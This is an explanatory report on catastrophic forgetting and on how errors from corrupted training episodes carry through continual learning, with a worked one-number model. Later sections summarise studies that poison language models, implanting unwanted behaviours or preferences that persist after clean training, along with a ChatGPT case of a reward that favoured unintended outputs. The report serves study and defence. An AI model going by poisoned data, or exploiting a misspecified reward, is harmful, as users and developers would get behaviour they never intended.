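# Error propagation and catastrophic forgetting when AI systems are updated in sequence

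## How a system learns in sequence and why new learning damages old

Continual learning is the training of one AI system on a series of tasks, with each round of training starting from where the previous one ended. Developers usually train a neural network differently, by gathering all the data first and training on it together. A robot that moves to new surroundings learns in sequence, as does a language model that its developer keeps extending.

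This arrangement can cause two kinds of damage. Learning a later task can sharply lower performance on earlier ones, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. Learning from bad data can also cause errors in what the system learns afterwards. A later error is an inherited error if it would not have occurred had the earlier data been sound.

In this report, a task is one kind of problem with its own data. An episode is one batch of experience the system learns from, including the inputs and their labels, rewards or feedback. An update is the lasting change that one episode makes to the system.

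### Training, and what a sequence changes

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how slightly increasing each weight would change the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for calculating these effects through the layers of a network. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of the data, and training takes a very large number of steps.

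Suppose a developer trains a model on a shuffled mix of examples from two tasks, A and B. A step that improves B may raise the loss on A, but examples of A soon appear again, and training on them moves the weights back. Over time the weights settle where both losses are low, if such a point exists.

Now suppose the developer trains the system on all of A and then all of B. During the second phase, the loss contains no term for A, so the weights can move anywhere that lowers B's loss, and no step corrects for it if performance on A gets worse. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, calls such updates "oblivious" to past knowledge. They do no harm while the data stay well mixed, but they become a problem once the data shift over time.

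### Three places where learned material resides

The weights are the first store of what a system has learned, and the hardest to inspect. A network spreads its learning across one shared set of weights, so no weight belongs to a single fact or task, and every update changes the same weights that hold what it learned earlier.

The second is the replay buffer, a store of examples from earlier tasks. The training program mixes these examples into the training for a new task, a practice called replay. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) trained a game-playing agent on six Atari games one after another, using two buffers of about 262,000 observations each. The short-term buffer holds the most recent observations and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. The long-term buffer keeps a uniform random sample of everything so far, in 512 stretches of 512 observations, so that games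 from early in the sequence stay represented. Both buffers are used to train the agent's world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. The agent then learns its behaviour from trajectories that this network generates.

The third store, agent memory, is used by language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps and uses tools. The agent saves written records or instructions and reads them again in later tasks, while its weights stay fixed. Examples are CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that the coding agent Claude Code reads when a session begins, and searchable archives of an agent's past attempts. Adding a note leaves the existing notes unchanged, unlike a weight update, which changes existing weights. An agent can still lose material by deleting or rewriting a record, or by failing to retrieve it when it would help,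 but the mechanism is different, and the mathematics below applies only to weights.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

The problem became widely known through two papers by psychologists asking whether neural networks, then usually called connectionist networks, could model human memory. In the first, published in 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network simple addition in roughly the order a child might learn it, first sums involving a one and then sums involving a two.

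The network had 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. Each of the two digits in a sum had its own 12 input units, and any digit activated three neighbouring units. The last four input units marked the arithmetic operation. Consecutive digits shared two of their three active units, so the inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 shared five of their six active digit units, although the answers differ.

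McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on the ones until it made no errors and then switched to the twos. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review, reports that it fell to 20% within five passes and 1% after five more, and that the network gave no correct answers by the fifteenth.

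People forget too, but more slowly. McCloskey and Cohen compared their network with the human subjects of a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood. Those subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance), then learned to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. Their memory of the first list declined gradually as they learned the second. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a closely similar task, its memory of the first list collapsed.

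Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached the same result on a different kind of task. His networks studied items in sequence and then had to recognise them. They rapidly forgot even well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also failed to get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as learning went on, which one would expect a memory to do. Ratcliff tried several design changes, including starting with a network that had some prior learning and adding a context signal, but none solved the problem.

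Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the addition network and confirmed the collapse. Of 16 problems involving a one, the network got an average of 8.6 right after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five. To test how much it had really lost, they retrained it on the ones together with a new set of problems involving a three. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the threes, rising from 12.5% correct on the ones to 86.3% in three passes and 97.5% in five, whereas a network trained on both sets for the first time learned them equally fast. So the weights had kept some information about the old sums even though the outputs no longer showed it. French notes that later work also found deeper forgetting, which quick retraining does not repair.

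In a further simulation, Hetherington and Seidenberg phased new problems in while phasing old ones out, much as a school workbook does. They stopped training the network on the ones problems after the fortieth pass. After 35 more passes and 2,730 training trials on other problems, it still answered 91% of the ones problems correctly. They concluded that strictly separating the problem sets had caused much of the forgetting. This is a fair point about how children learn arithmetic, but it is less reassuring for anyone who runs a system that learns in strict sequence, because the remedy requires old examples that are no longer available.

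### Stability and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is hard to remove because it comes from the same shared weights that let a network generalise. When the network learns from one example, those weights change, and so does its response to similar inputs it has never seen. An update for one task can change its response to another task in the same way. French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of a general problem for any model of memory, which is how to make a system sensitive to new input without letting that input disrupt it.

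This is usually called the stability–plasticity dilemma, and it is older than the addition experiment. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2*, a paper on brain-inspired control of autonomous systems, notes that the dilemma was documented before the problem of catastrophic forgetting, and describes it as balancing fast learning with stable memory. Alyahya and colleagues add transfer as a further aim: earlier learning should speed up later learning, or later learning should improve earlier skills. Transfer requires tasks to share something, and this sharing exposes them to interference.

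*The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes a failure at each end of the scale between plasticity and stability. One is catastrophic forgetting, and the other is entrenchment, in which early items become so fixed in the weights that the network can hardly learn later ones. In older networks, entrenchment happened because each unit passed its input through an S-shaped curve, and the size of a weight change depended on the curve's slope at the unit's current output. For an output y between 0 and 1, the slope is y(1 − y), which is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.01 at an output of 0.99. When a unit's output had settled near 0 or 1, its weights therefore barely changed, even if the output was completely wrong.

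Mermillod and colleagues added a constant of 0.1 to the slope so that it never reached zero. In their simulations, the advantage of early items then disappeared, and it returned when they removed the constant. They also observed that networks whose weights had become entrenched forgot far less when new items arrived in sequence, because the entrenchment that made them bad at learning late material also protected the early material.

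### Why an update to one task costs another

Forgetting is simplest to derive exactly in a network whose features are fixed. Features here are numbers that the network computes from its input. Only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features, keeps learning. In practice, developers often freeze the body of a large pretrained network and train a small new layer on top. The derivation below follows Störk.

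Write f for the list of feature values that an input produces and w for the list of weights. The network's prediction is the weighted sum w · f. Suppose it has learned task A as well as it can, and that learning task B then changes the weights by an amount D. For any input belonging to A, the prediction shifts by D · f. With a squared-error loss (half the squared difference between prediction and target) the average loss on A goes up by half the average of (D · f)². Any noise in A's labels adds the same amount before and after, so it drops out of the comparison. Multiplying out the square gives

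increase in A's loss = ½ Dᵀ S_A D

where Dᵀ is D written as a row, and S_A is a square table of averages. The entry in row i and column j of S_A is the average, over A's inputs, of feature i times feature j. The table therefore records which directions in the space of features A actually uses, and how strongly. There is no approximation in the formula as long as the features stay fixed.

In a simple example with two features, the first has an average squared value of 1 in A's inputs and the second is always zero. S_A then has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. An update of (0.6, 0.8) to the weights raises A's loss by ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. An update of (0, 0.8) leaves A's loss unchanged, because it changes only the weight on the feature that is always zero. The second update is nearly as large as the first (length 0.8 versus 1), so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to the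 harm it does.

Gradient descent can easily produce the harmful update. Suppose B consists of a single example with features (0.6, 0.8), for which the current prediction is too low by 1. Gradient descent moves the weights along the features of the example it is learning from, and it stops at D = (0.6, 0.8), which raises the prediction by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The update (0, 1.25) also raises it by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but leaves A untouched. Gradient descent reaches D because D is the smaller change to the weights and the loss did not include A.

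A harmless direction can combine several features. If both features always have the same value in A's inputs, again with an average square of 1, all four entries of S_A equal 1. The update (0.6, 0.8) then raises A's loss by ½ × 1.4² = 0.98, while (0.6, −0.6) leaves it unchanged because its two effects cancel on every input in A. Protecting a task thus means preserving certain combinations of weights, which a list of "important" individual weights would miss.

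### When the damage is avoidable

An update D is harmless to A exactly when S_A D = 0, meaning D lies wholly in directions that A does not use. By Störk's test, which follows from this condition, the system can learn B fully without forgetting any of A if some solution to B lies in such a direction from the present weights. If none does, the system may still be able to learn part of B without forgetting. Two tasks that use entirely separate directions need not interfere. In Störk's simulations of such tasks, B's loss fell to zero while A's stayed at zero to within rounding error. Methods that steer updates into directions A does not use appear later, with the other choices of how to update.

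Damage becomes unavoidable when the tasks use the same direction and need different weights along it. Suppose tasks A and B share one feature, with an average squared value of 1 in both, and the best weight is 0 for A and 1 for B. A weight of w then gives a loss of ½w² on A and ½(1 − w)² on B. Training on B without protecting A ends at w = 1, where the loss on A is 0.5. Fully protecting A keeps w at 0, where the loss on B is 0.5. The lowest total loss is 0.25, at w = ½, and no training method can do better with a single shared weight. Störk's larger simulations show the same pattern. In one with conflicting tasks, ordinary training raised the loss on A by 13.94, while protecting A held its loss at zero and left exactly 13.94 of unlearned loss on B.

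That minimum holds for a predictor that cannot identify the current task. If the inputs reveal the task, the network can in principle produce a different output for each task, which removes the conflict. Giving each task its own weights could also remove the conflict, but it would prevent transfer between tasks.

The ones and twos in the addition experiment were compatible, even though they had many input units in common. Hetherington and Seidenberg report that the same network learned all the sums when the problems were mixed together, so weights existed that solved both sets. Training on the twos alone did not lead to those weights.

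Protecting old tasks also leaves less room for new ones, because a direction reserved for an old task can't be used for a new one. This stability–plasticity trade-off can be worked out by counting directions. If each task occupies r directions in a space of d features, no free directions remain after d/r dissimilar tasks. With 24 features and two directions per task, the limit is twelve tasks. In Störk's simulations, losses began to rise at the predicted point.

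### Deep networks, where the features move too

Most networks train all their layers, so the features change as the network learns B. The table S_A described task A at the start but no longer does at the end. French describes learning as movement through the space of possible weights, from a point that solves the old items to one that solves the new ones. A short move would do little harm if this space were smooth, but it has what he calls weight cliffs, where even a small step radically disrupts earlier learning.

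Störk compared the fixed-feature formula's predictions with measured forgetting. On handwritten-digit tasks with frozen features, the correlation was 0.999. In shallow networks with all layers trained, it was still 0.93 to 0.95 at moderate step sizes. In deeper networks it dropped to between 0.2 and 0.4, which is too weak to base decisions on.

The formula becomes exact if one replaces S_A with the curvature of A's loss (how sharply the loss bends as the weights change), averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, counting the early part of the line more heavily. If A was not fully learned beforehand, the formula has another term, which can be negative, so learning B may even improve A. With the averaged curvature, Störk's correlation returned to 1.00 at every depth tested. This was guaranteed because the corrected formula is an identity of calculus. The formula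 also requires the new weights and some of A's data, so it can explain forgetting after training on B but can't predict it beforehand.

A second version of the result does not use curvature and holds for any network. If the error is squared and the network has fully learned task A, forgetting equals half the average squared change in the network's outputs on A's inputs, regardless of how far the weights moved or which layers changed. For language models, which output probabilities, the corresponding quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions on the old material. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

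### How far language models learn in sequence in 2026

Deployed language models learn in sequence in a limited and mostly supervised way, most often through successive releases. A developer first trains a base model on a large, mixed body of text, then trains it further in stages, on examples of good answers and with rewards for solving problems. A new release may also start from the weights of an existing model. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. There are only a few stages, though, and the developer still has most of the old data and can mix some of it back in.

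Broad early training may give some protection. French describes 1993 work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain and found that later items no longer caused catastrophic interference, apparently because new examples resembled what the network already knew. Today's language models have had far more of this early training, and they still forget. When Störk trained language models on four kinds of text in turn, the loss on earlier kinds rose by 0.16 to 0.40 nats per token (a token is a word or piece of a word, and a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss). This means the probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 15% to 33% on (geometric) average. Genuine conflict between the texts could explain at most 0.005 nats of the increase. A single predictor could therefore, in principle, have avoided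 at least 97% of the forgetting, though this doesn't show that such a predictor can be found without the old text.

The second form is an agent with written memory. It changes from one task to the next without training, when the agent or a user edits its notes. The notes are easy to write and read, and they do not interfere with one another through shared weights. However, the model must find the right note and fit it into the text it can process at once, and language models still cope poorly with a lot of interrelated detail in that text.

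Updating a model's weights from live use remains rare. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does it as often as every five hours. Most developers hold back because training indiscriminately on live use can degrade existing abilities as readily as it adds new ones, and because for many real interactions nobody knows what the model should have learned.

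## How an error in one update reaches later updates through weights and replayed data

Inherited errors pass from one update to later ones, unlike forgetting, which affects what the system learned earlier. They usually come from a corrupted episode, meaning one with wrong labels, rewards or content. The corruption may be accidental, as with careless labelling, or deliberate, which researchers call poisoning.

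### What it means for one update to depend on another

Update B depends on update A if changing A would have changed what B did to the system. To test this, an experimenter trains the system on the whole sequence, then trains it again from the same starting point with only the episode behind A altered, for instance by correcting wrong labels. If B makes the same change to the system in both runs, B does not depend on A. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the experimenter has to fix the random choices or average over several pairs of runs.

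Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) measure how bias passes between tasks in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They train one model on a sequence of tasks and another on the same sequence with the bias strengthened in one task's data, then compare the two models on the other tasks. They compare the models only at the same balance of stability and plasticity, since that balance also affects how much bias passes from task to task.

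An error in one update does not necessarily change the next. Suppose a network has two fixed features, and task A uses only the first while task B uses only the second. Training on a corrupted version of A leaves a wrong weight on the first feature. That feature is zero for all of B's inputs, so the wrong weight does not affect the prediction errors used to train on B, and B's update is the same as it would have been without the corruption. But training on B does not correct the wrong weight either, so it remains in the network and will interfere with any later task that uses the first feature.

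Similarity between tasks is also a poor guide to whether an error will pass between them. Two almost identical tasks are independent if the developer trains a separate model from scratch on each. But in one experiment by Lee and colleagues, a bias about colour passed from one task to another even though the tasks had no classes in common.

A later update can depend on an earlier one without harm, as it does whenever earlier learning speeds up later learning. A later update can even depend on an earlier fault because it partly corrects that fault.

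### Faulty weights as a starting point

Training on a corrupted episode moves the weights towards wrong answers, and training on the next episode starts from those saved weights. The program uses them to calculate the loss on the new examples, so gradient descent takes different steps than it would have from uncorrupted weights. Part of the error usually remains when this training ends.

Sometimes the new data cannot correct the fault. With fixed features, suppose the fault has displaced the weights by D. The gradient of B's loss then changes by S_B D, where S_B is the matrix of average feature products for B's inputs, built in the same way as S_A for task A. If S_B D is zero, B's update is the same as it would have been without the fault, and the fault remains in full. In other cases, training on B reduces the fault but ends before removing it. Methods that prevent forgetting make this more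 likely because they keep the weights close to their old values, whether or not those values are faulty.

### A model with one number

The effect of retention is easiest to see in a system that consists of a single number, w. Each episode t teaches a target m_t, and the update moves w part of the way towards it:

w_t = (1 − a) w_(t−1) + a m_t

Here a is a fraction between 0 and 1. A small a means strong retention and slow learning. In this example, w starts at 0, a is 0.5, and the correct targets are 2, 2 and 4. In the corrupted run, the second target is 10 instead of 2.

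| Update | Sound target | w, sound run | Target used in corrupted run | w, corrupted run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 4 | 4.75 | 2 |

The error halves with each update. In general, a target that is wrong by d leaves an error of a·d immediately and a(1 − a)^k·d after k further updates. If a is constant, this error does not depend on the later targets.

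The third update depends on the second. It raises w by 1.25 in the sound run and lowers w by 0.75 in the corrupted run, although the third episode is the same and sound in both. This makes faults hard to locate from the outside. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, call this an "attribution dilemma" because a large change in the weights may come from a corrupted task or from a sound task that is correcting earlier corruption.

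If a is 0.1 instead, the corrupted target causes an initial error of only 0.8, compared with 4 when a is 0.5. But about 35% of that error remains after ten more updates, compared with 0.1% when a is 0.5. Stronger retention preserves everything longer, including errors, so the system with a = 0.1 has the larger error from the third later update onwards (0.58 against 0.50 at that update).

Whether this retention does more harm overall depends on how harm grows with the error. Added up over all future updates, the error comes to 8 in both systems, the full amount by which the target was wrong. If harm is proportional to the error, retention spreads the same total harm over more updates. If harm grows with the square of the error, the slow system does better, because its squared errors add up to about 3.4, compared with 21.3 for the faster system. However, the slow system also learns slowly from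 sound data. After the three sound targets it has reached only 0.74, while the faster system has reached 2.75.

### From one number to many weights

A common way to prevent forgetting produces the rule above in a simple case. It trains the model on each new task's loss plus a penalty equal to λ/2 times the squared distance from the previous weights. With a single weight w and a loss of ½(w − m)², the total is smallest at w = (m + λw_(t−1))/(1 + λ). This is the same rule with a = 1/(1 + λ), so a = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and a = 0.1 to λ = 9.

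Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, prove a more general version for models with many weights. They compare the current model with one that skipped a particular task and learned all the others. After k further tasks, the distance between the two sets of weights is at most

(L/λ) · ρ^k, where ρ = λ/(μ + λ)

L is the steepest possible slope of the loss, and μ is its lowest curvature in the region where training happens. If μ is positive, ρ is below 1 and the influence of the skipped task fades at least that fast. With μ = 1, ρ equals 1 − a. Hu and colleagues tested the bound on 30 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After they removed several tasks, the measured distance was 0.0465 and the bound was 0.0899, about twice as large. They want to remove tasks on request, but the λ that protects wanted knowledge also protects the influence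 of a task somebody wants removed.

In a model with many weights, an error can fade at different rates along different directions in the space of weights. In the linear case that Hu and Duan analyse, an update multiplies the average error along a direction by λ/(γ + λ), where λ is the penalty and γ is the curvature of the new data along that direction. With λ = 1, the factor is 0.5 where γ = 1 and about 0.91 where γ = 0.1. Where γ = 0, the factor is 1, so the error stays permanently, as it did on the unused feature above. A fault can therefore fade quickly on the kinds of input that the system receives often but persist on rare ones.

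The rate can also change over time. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) resists changes to a weight more strongly the more that weight mattered to earlier tasks, so weights become harder to change as tasks accumulate. If all tasks are equally informative, the one-number version of this rule makes w roughly the average of all targets so far. A target that is wrong by 8 then leaves an error of about 8/t after t updates, wherever in the sequence it occurred. The error shrinks more slowly than it would under repeated halving, and it approaches zero only if the share of corrupted targets does too.

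### Faulty examples in the replay buffer

A fault stays in the weights only to the extent that later training fails to remove it, but replay can teach it again. If the buffer holds examples from the corrupted episode with their wrong labels, replaying them pulls the weights back towards the wrong answers at every later update until those examples leave the buffer.

In the one-number model, suppose that corrupted examples make up a tenth of the material in every later update, so that each later target is wrong by 0.8. With a = 0.5, the error starts at 4 as before, then goes to 2.4, 1.6 and 1.2, and levels off at 0.8 instead of falling to zero. The value of a affects how fast the error approaches this limit, but not the limit itself. If the buffer keeps a uniform sample of the whole history, the corrupted share shrinks as the sequence grows, and so does the limit. Otherwise, somebody has to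 remove the corrupted examples from the buffer to lower it.

Replay can also protect a system. If the current episode is corrupted and the stored examples are sound, they pull the weights back. Hu and Duan split image data into 100 tasks and corrupted ten of them at random. The replay method iCaRL held up better than EWC, which they attribute to iCaRL's sound stored examples. When they corrupted tasks frequently, with a different kind of disturbance, iCaRL did significantly worse than the penalty-based methods.

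In *ErrorEraser*, Cao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave half the examples in some tasks wrong labels and measured accuracy on each task just after the network had learned it. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, average accuracy fell from 77.63% to 58.79% with the replay method DER++ and from 71.15% to 65.12% with EWC. These results don't establish that the replay buffer caused the larger fall, because both methods lost about 10 points on handwritten digits and the averages include the corrupted tasks. Isolating the buffer's effect would require rerunning the sequence with the same faulty weights and a clean buffer.

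### Where an error can grow

Later updates can only shrink an error in the one-number model, but in a deep network they can also amplify it. A deep network's loss has many minima, and a small change in the starting weights can determine which one training reaches. For example, the loss ¼(w² − 1)² for a single weight w has minima at −1 and +1 and a local maximum at 0. Gradient descent from the correct starting point of 0.01 leads to +1. If an earlier fault has moved the start to −0.01, gradient descent leads to −1, so the error grows from 0.02 to 2.

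At the ridge, the curvature is negative, and the bound from Hu and colleagues no longer guarantees that the error shrinks. With μ = −0.5 and λ = 2, ρ is 4/3, and the bound grows about 18-fold over ten updates. Because this is only an upper bound, its growth doesn't show that the error itself grows.

*One Rank at a Time* (Alizadeh Vandchali, Liao and Kyrillidis, 2025) studies another way for errors to grow. Its learner builds a linear rule out of simple components. It fits the strongest component first, subtracts what that component explains from the targets, then fits the next component to what remains. If the first fit is slightly off, the remainder is off too, so the learner fits the next component to partly wrong targets, and the error in that fit carries over to later ones.

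In their worst-case bound on the final error, each further step multiplies an early error by a factor of the form 2 + 6σ/T. Here σ is the strength of the component being fitted (its singular value), and T is the gap in strength between it and the weaker components after it. For a component of strength 5, the factor is 12 if the next component has strength 2 (a gap of 3) and 32 if it has strength 4 (a gap of 1). A small gap is dangerous because the learner can easily confuse components of similar strength. Since the gap is never larger than σ, the factor is always at least 8. The bound applies only while the accumulated error stays below half the gap between the strengths.

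Their experiments tested how to divide a fixed budget of training steps among the components. The final error was lowest when the learner spent more steps on early components, higher with an equal split, and highest when it spent more on late ones. The pattern was similar when they adapted small image networks to new classes by adding three simple components to the weights, one after another. Neither experiment quite proves that errors propagate, because the first component also carries the most signal and would deserve extra steps even if they didn't. The components also belong to a single problem, so the factors are weak evidence of how errors grow across separate tasks.

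### Bias carried from task to task

The experiments by Lee and colleagues come closer to the definition of dependence, since they change one task and keep the rest the same. They study spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but have nothing to do with the right answer. Their main data set divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. Within a task, most training images of half the classes were in greyscale, and most of the other half were in colour, so a network could partly sort the images by colour instead of by content. The bias had seven levels, from an even split (level 0) to 99% (level 6).

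To measure a trained model's bias, they took the test images it classified correctly, switched each between colour and greyscale, and counted how many it then got wrong. They also used two other data sets. In one, the model had to sort photographs of faces into young and old, with gender as the misleading cue. In the other, noise in the images marked one class.

In the simplest experiment, a network learned a biased or unbiased first task and then an unbiased second one. With ordinary training, which does not protect against forgetting, the effect was small. The bias on the second task was 11.53% after a biased first task and 10.72% after an unbiased one. On face images, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that ordinary training did not carry the first task's bias forward at all. The difference was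 larger with methods that prevent forgetting, and it mostly grew as the settings favoured stability more.

When the first task was unbiased and the second was biased, learning the second also made the model more biased on the first. This backward transfer was strongest with ordinary training and grew as the settings favoured plasticity. It could not occur with PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task and freezes them afterwards. Favouring plasticity therefore limits the transfer of bias to later tasks but increases its transfer to earlier ones.

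The network's internal features support the idea that the weights carry the bias. Lee and colleagues compared these features for colour and greyscale test images from the second task. The two sets grew less alike as the first task's bias increased and as the protection against forgetting became stronger, although nothing in the second task's data trained the network to separate the two kinds of image.

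They then extended the sequence to ten tasks and made only the first biased. In most cases the bias was still measurable on the tenth task, after nine unbiased ones, especially at settings that favoured stability. Accuracy on the tenth task was roughly the same whether or not the first had been biased, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias. Biases also accumulated. In a sequence of five tasks, the bias on the unbiased last task rose with the number of biased tasks before it. In a sequence of three, a gender bias from the first task and a bias about smiling from the second both reached the third in most cases.

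The one-number model fits one result of the last experiment well. The gender bias from the first task carried over to the third task most strongly at the most stable settings, but for two of the three methods, the smiling bias from the second task carried over most strongly at intermediate settings. The network has no earlier knowledge to retain when it learns the first task, so it learns that bias in full, and stronger retention can only preserve more of it. In the second task, stronger retention reduces how much of the bias the network learns but later preserves more of what it learned. In the model, the share of the second task's bias that remains after one more update is a(1 − a), which is 0.09 for a = 0.1, 0.25 for a = 0.5 and 0.09 again for a = 0.9. Lee and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

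### One corrupted task in a sequence

Deliberate or severe data corruption can do much more damage when a network learns tasks in sequence than when it learns them together. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) corrupted the images of one task out of five and trained a network on the same data in both ways. When the network learned all the classes together, accuracy on the untouched classes changed by about one point at most. When it learned the tasks in sequence, without a replay buffer, the more harmful of two kinds of corruption lowered final accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 points on later ones. Unlike sequential training, joint training kept supplying sound examples of the other classes.

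The damage varied greatly. The milder corruption lowered scores on earlier tasks by 3.2 points and did not harm later ones. With EWC, neither kind of corruption harmed later tasks, but EWC retained so little of the earlier tasks in those runs, even on clean data, that it is hard to conclude much from the comparison.

When Pawlak and colleagues strengthened the protection against forgetting, the loss on later tasks fell from 12.6 points to 7.4, but the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. This seems at first to be the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. The corrupted task came after other tasks, so stronger retention probably limited how much of the corruption the network learned, which would explain the smaller loss on later tasks. A network with weak retention forgets much of the earlier tasks anyway, so it has less to lose on them. The retention method, Learning without Forgetting,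 may also have added to the loss on earlier tasks. It trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs on the new task's images, and corrupted images are poorly suited to that.

Pawlak and colleagues found that corrupting the first task did the most harm to later training. The one-number model fails in this respect, because with a constant a, a fault in the first task has the most time to fade and should matter least at the end. A likely reason for the greater harm is that the first task shapes the features on which all later learning builds. When Cao and colleagues put wrong labels only in the first of five tasks, the network also learned the later, correctly labelled tasks less well. In their example images, a network trained this way relied more on the background and less on the animal's face.

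Repeated corruption is harder still. Hu and Duan prove that no method that works by penalising weight changes can guarantee that the error eventually vanishes if a fixed share of all tasks is corrupted and the corruption consistently pushes in one direction. This is because consistent corruption looks just like a genuine change in the data. In the one-number model, if every tenth target is 8 too high, w ends up 0.8 too high on average, whatever the value of a.

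### How long poisoned data last in language models

Language models allow a larger-scale test of whether an error fades, because the later stages of their training may be clean. The error usually does fade, but at very uneven rates. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) implanted an unwanted behaviour during training and then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the training, even though the behaviour had been almost equally reliable in all the models right after poisoning. Two models can therefore show the same fault now and keep it for different lengths of time. This could not happen in the one-number model, where the present error and *a* determine all later errors.

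The kind of later training also matters, and perhaps the size of the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports on models whose early training text contained material that favoured certain answers. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, the strongest dose of this material raised the preference for those answers by 18.6 percentage points. After clean training on examples of good answers, 7.4 points remained, or about 40% of the effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% remained. Weaker doses had smaller effects, but a larger share of the effect survived clean training. In the smallest model, the effect of the lowest dose fell from 3.0 points to 1.8.

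The effect of accidental contamination also fades with further training, but the findings on model size are less reassuring. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted test questions into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run, and trained matching models without them. The leaked questions raised test scores sharply, and the advantage shrank as training continued. Both sets of models then received the same final training on clean data. Among models trained on example answers, the larger ones memorised more of the leaked material. Scores before the final stage are therefore a poor guide to the leak's effect afterwards, and Kocyigit and Yildirim recommend checking again at the end. Because this study measured test scores and the other measured a preference, the two leave open whether larger models lose faults more easily.

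Adding good data does not reliably dilute the effect of bad data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* reports that when researchers fine-tuned a model on poisoned and clean examples together, the number of poisoned examples determined the outcome and the amount of clean data made very little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model picked up an unwanted trait from a fixed set of 600 poisoned examples. Adding clean examples of the same kind could strengthen the trait, and in both models tested it was strongest when the poisoned share was intermediate. When the clean examples were general instruction data, the model almost never showed the trait. These experiments used a single round of training, not a sequence of updates. But a replay buffer also mixes a few faulty examples with many sound ones, so the calculation above, in which a tenth of the material causes a tenth of the error, may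 be far off for a language model.

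## How an error returns through a system's own outputs and memory

A replay buffer can only repeat the faulty examples already in it, but a system that learns from its own outputs can create new ones. If a fault changes what a model writes, and the developer later trains on that writing, the training data will include new examples of the fault. Something similar happens when a language-model agent saves a record of a badly done task and consults it during the next one.

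The one-number model, in which each update normally shrinks an error by the factor 1 − a, shows what this feedback does. Suppose that a share s of each target now comes from the system's own last output, and the rest from sound data. If w is off by e, the target is off by s·e, and the error after the update is

(1 − a)e + a·s·e = (1 − a(1 − s))e

With a and s both at 0.5, 5.6% of the error remains after ten updates, compared with 0.1% with no self-generated data. With s = 1, the error never shrinks because there are no outside data to correct it.

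Developers usually train only on the model outputs that score well, and this selection can increase or reduce the error. If the kept outputs are off by g·e instead of e, the factor becomes 1 − a + a·s·g, and the error grows whenever s·g is above 1. With a and s both at 0.5, a selection rule that triples the error in the kept outputs (g = 3) makes the model's error grow about ninefold in ten updates. A rule that cuts the error in those outputs to a fifth (g = 0.2) makes the model's error fade almost as fast as it would without feedback.

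### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a fault in a deployed product in unusual detail. The models behind ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff checked these words only because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher, who had seen a few mentions of goblins, asked for the words to be included. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

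A few months later, with GPT-5.4, the habit was much stronger. A second investigation found that it was concentrated in responses written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, which came with an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

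The instruction explained part of this, but mentions had also been rising from one release to the next, so the staff suspected the training. They examined reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's answers and trains it to give more like the high-scoring ones, by comparing answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Nobody had intended this, so this report classes the training episodes as corrupted by accident.

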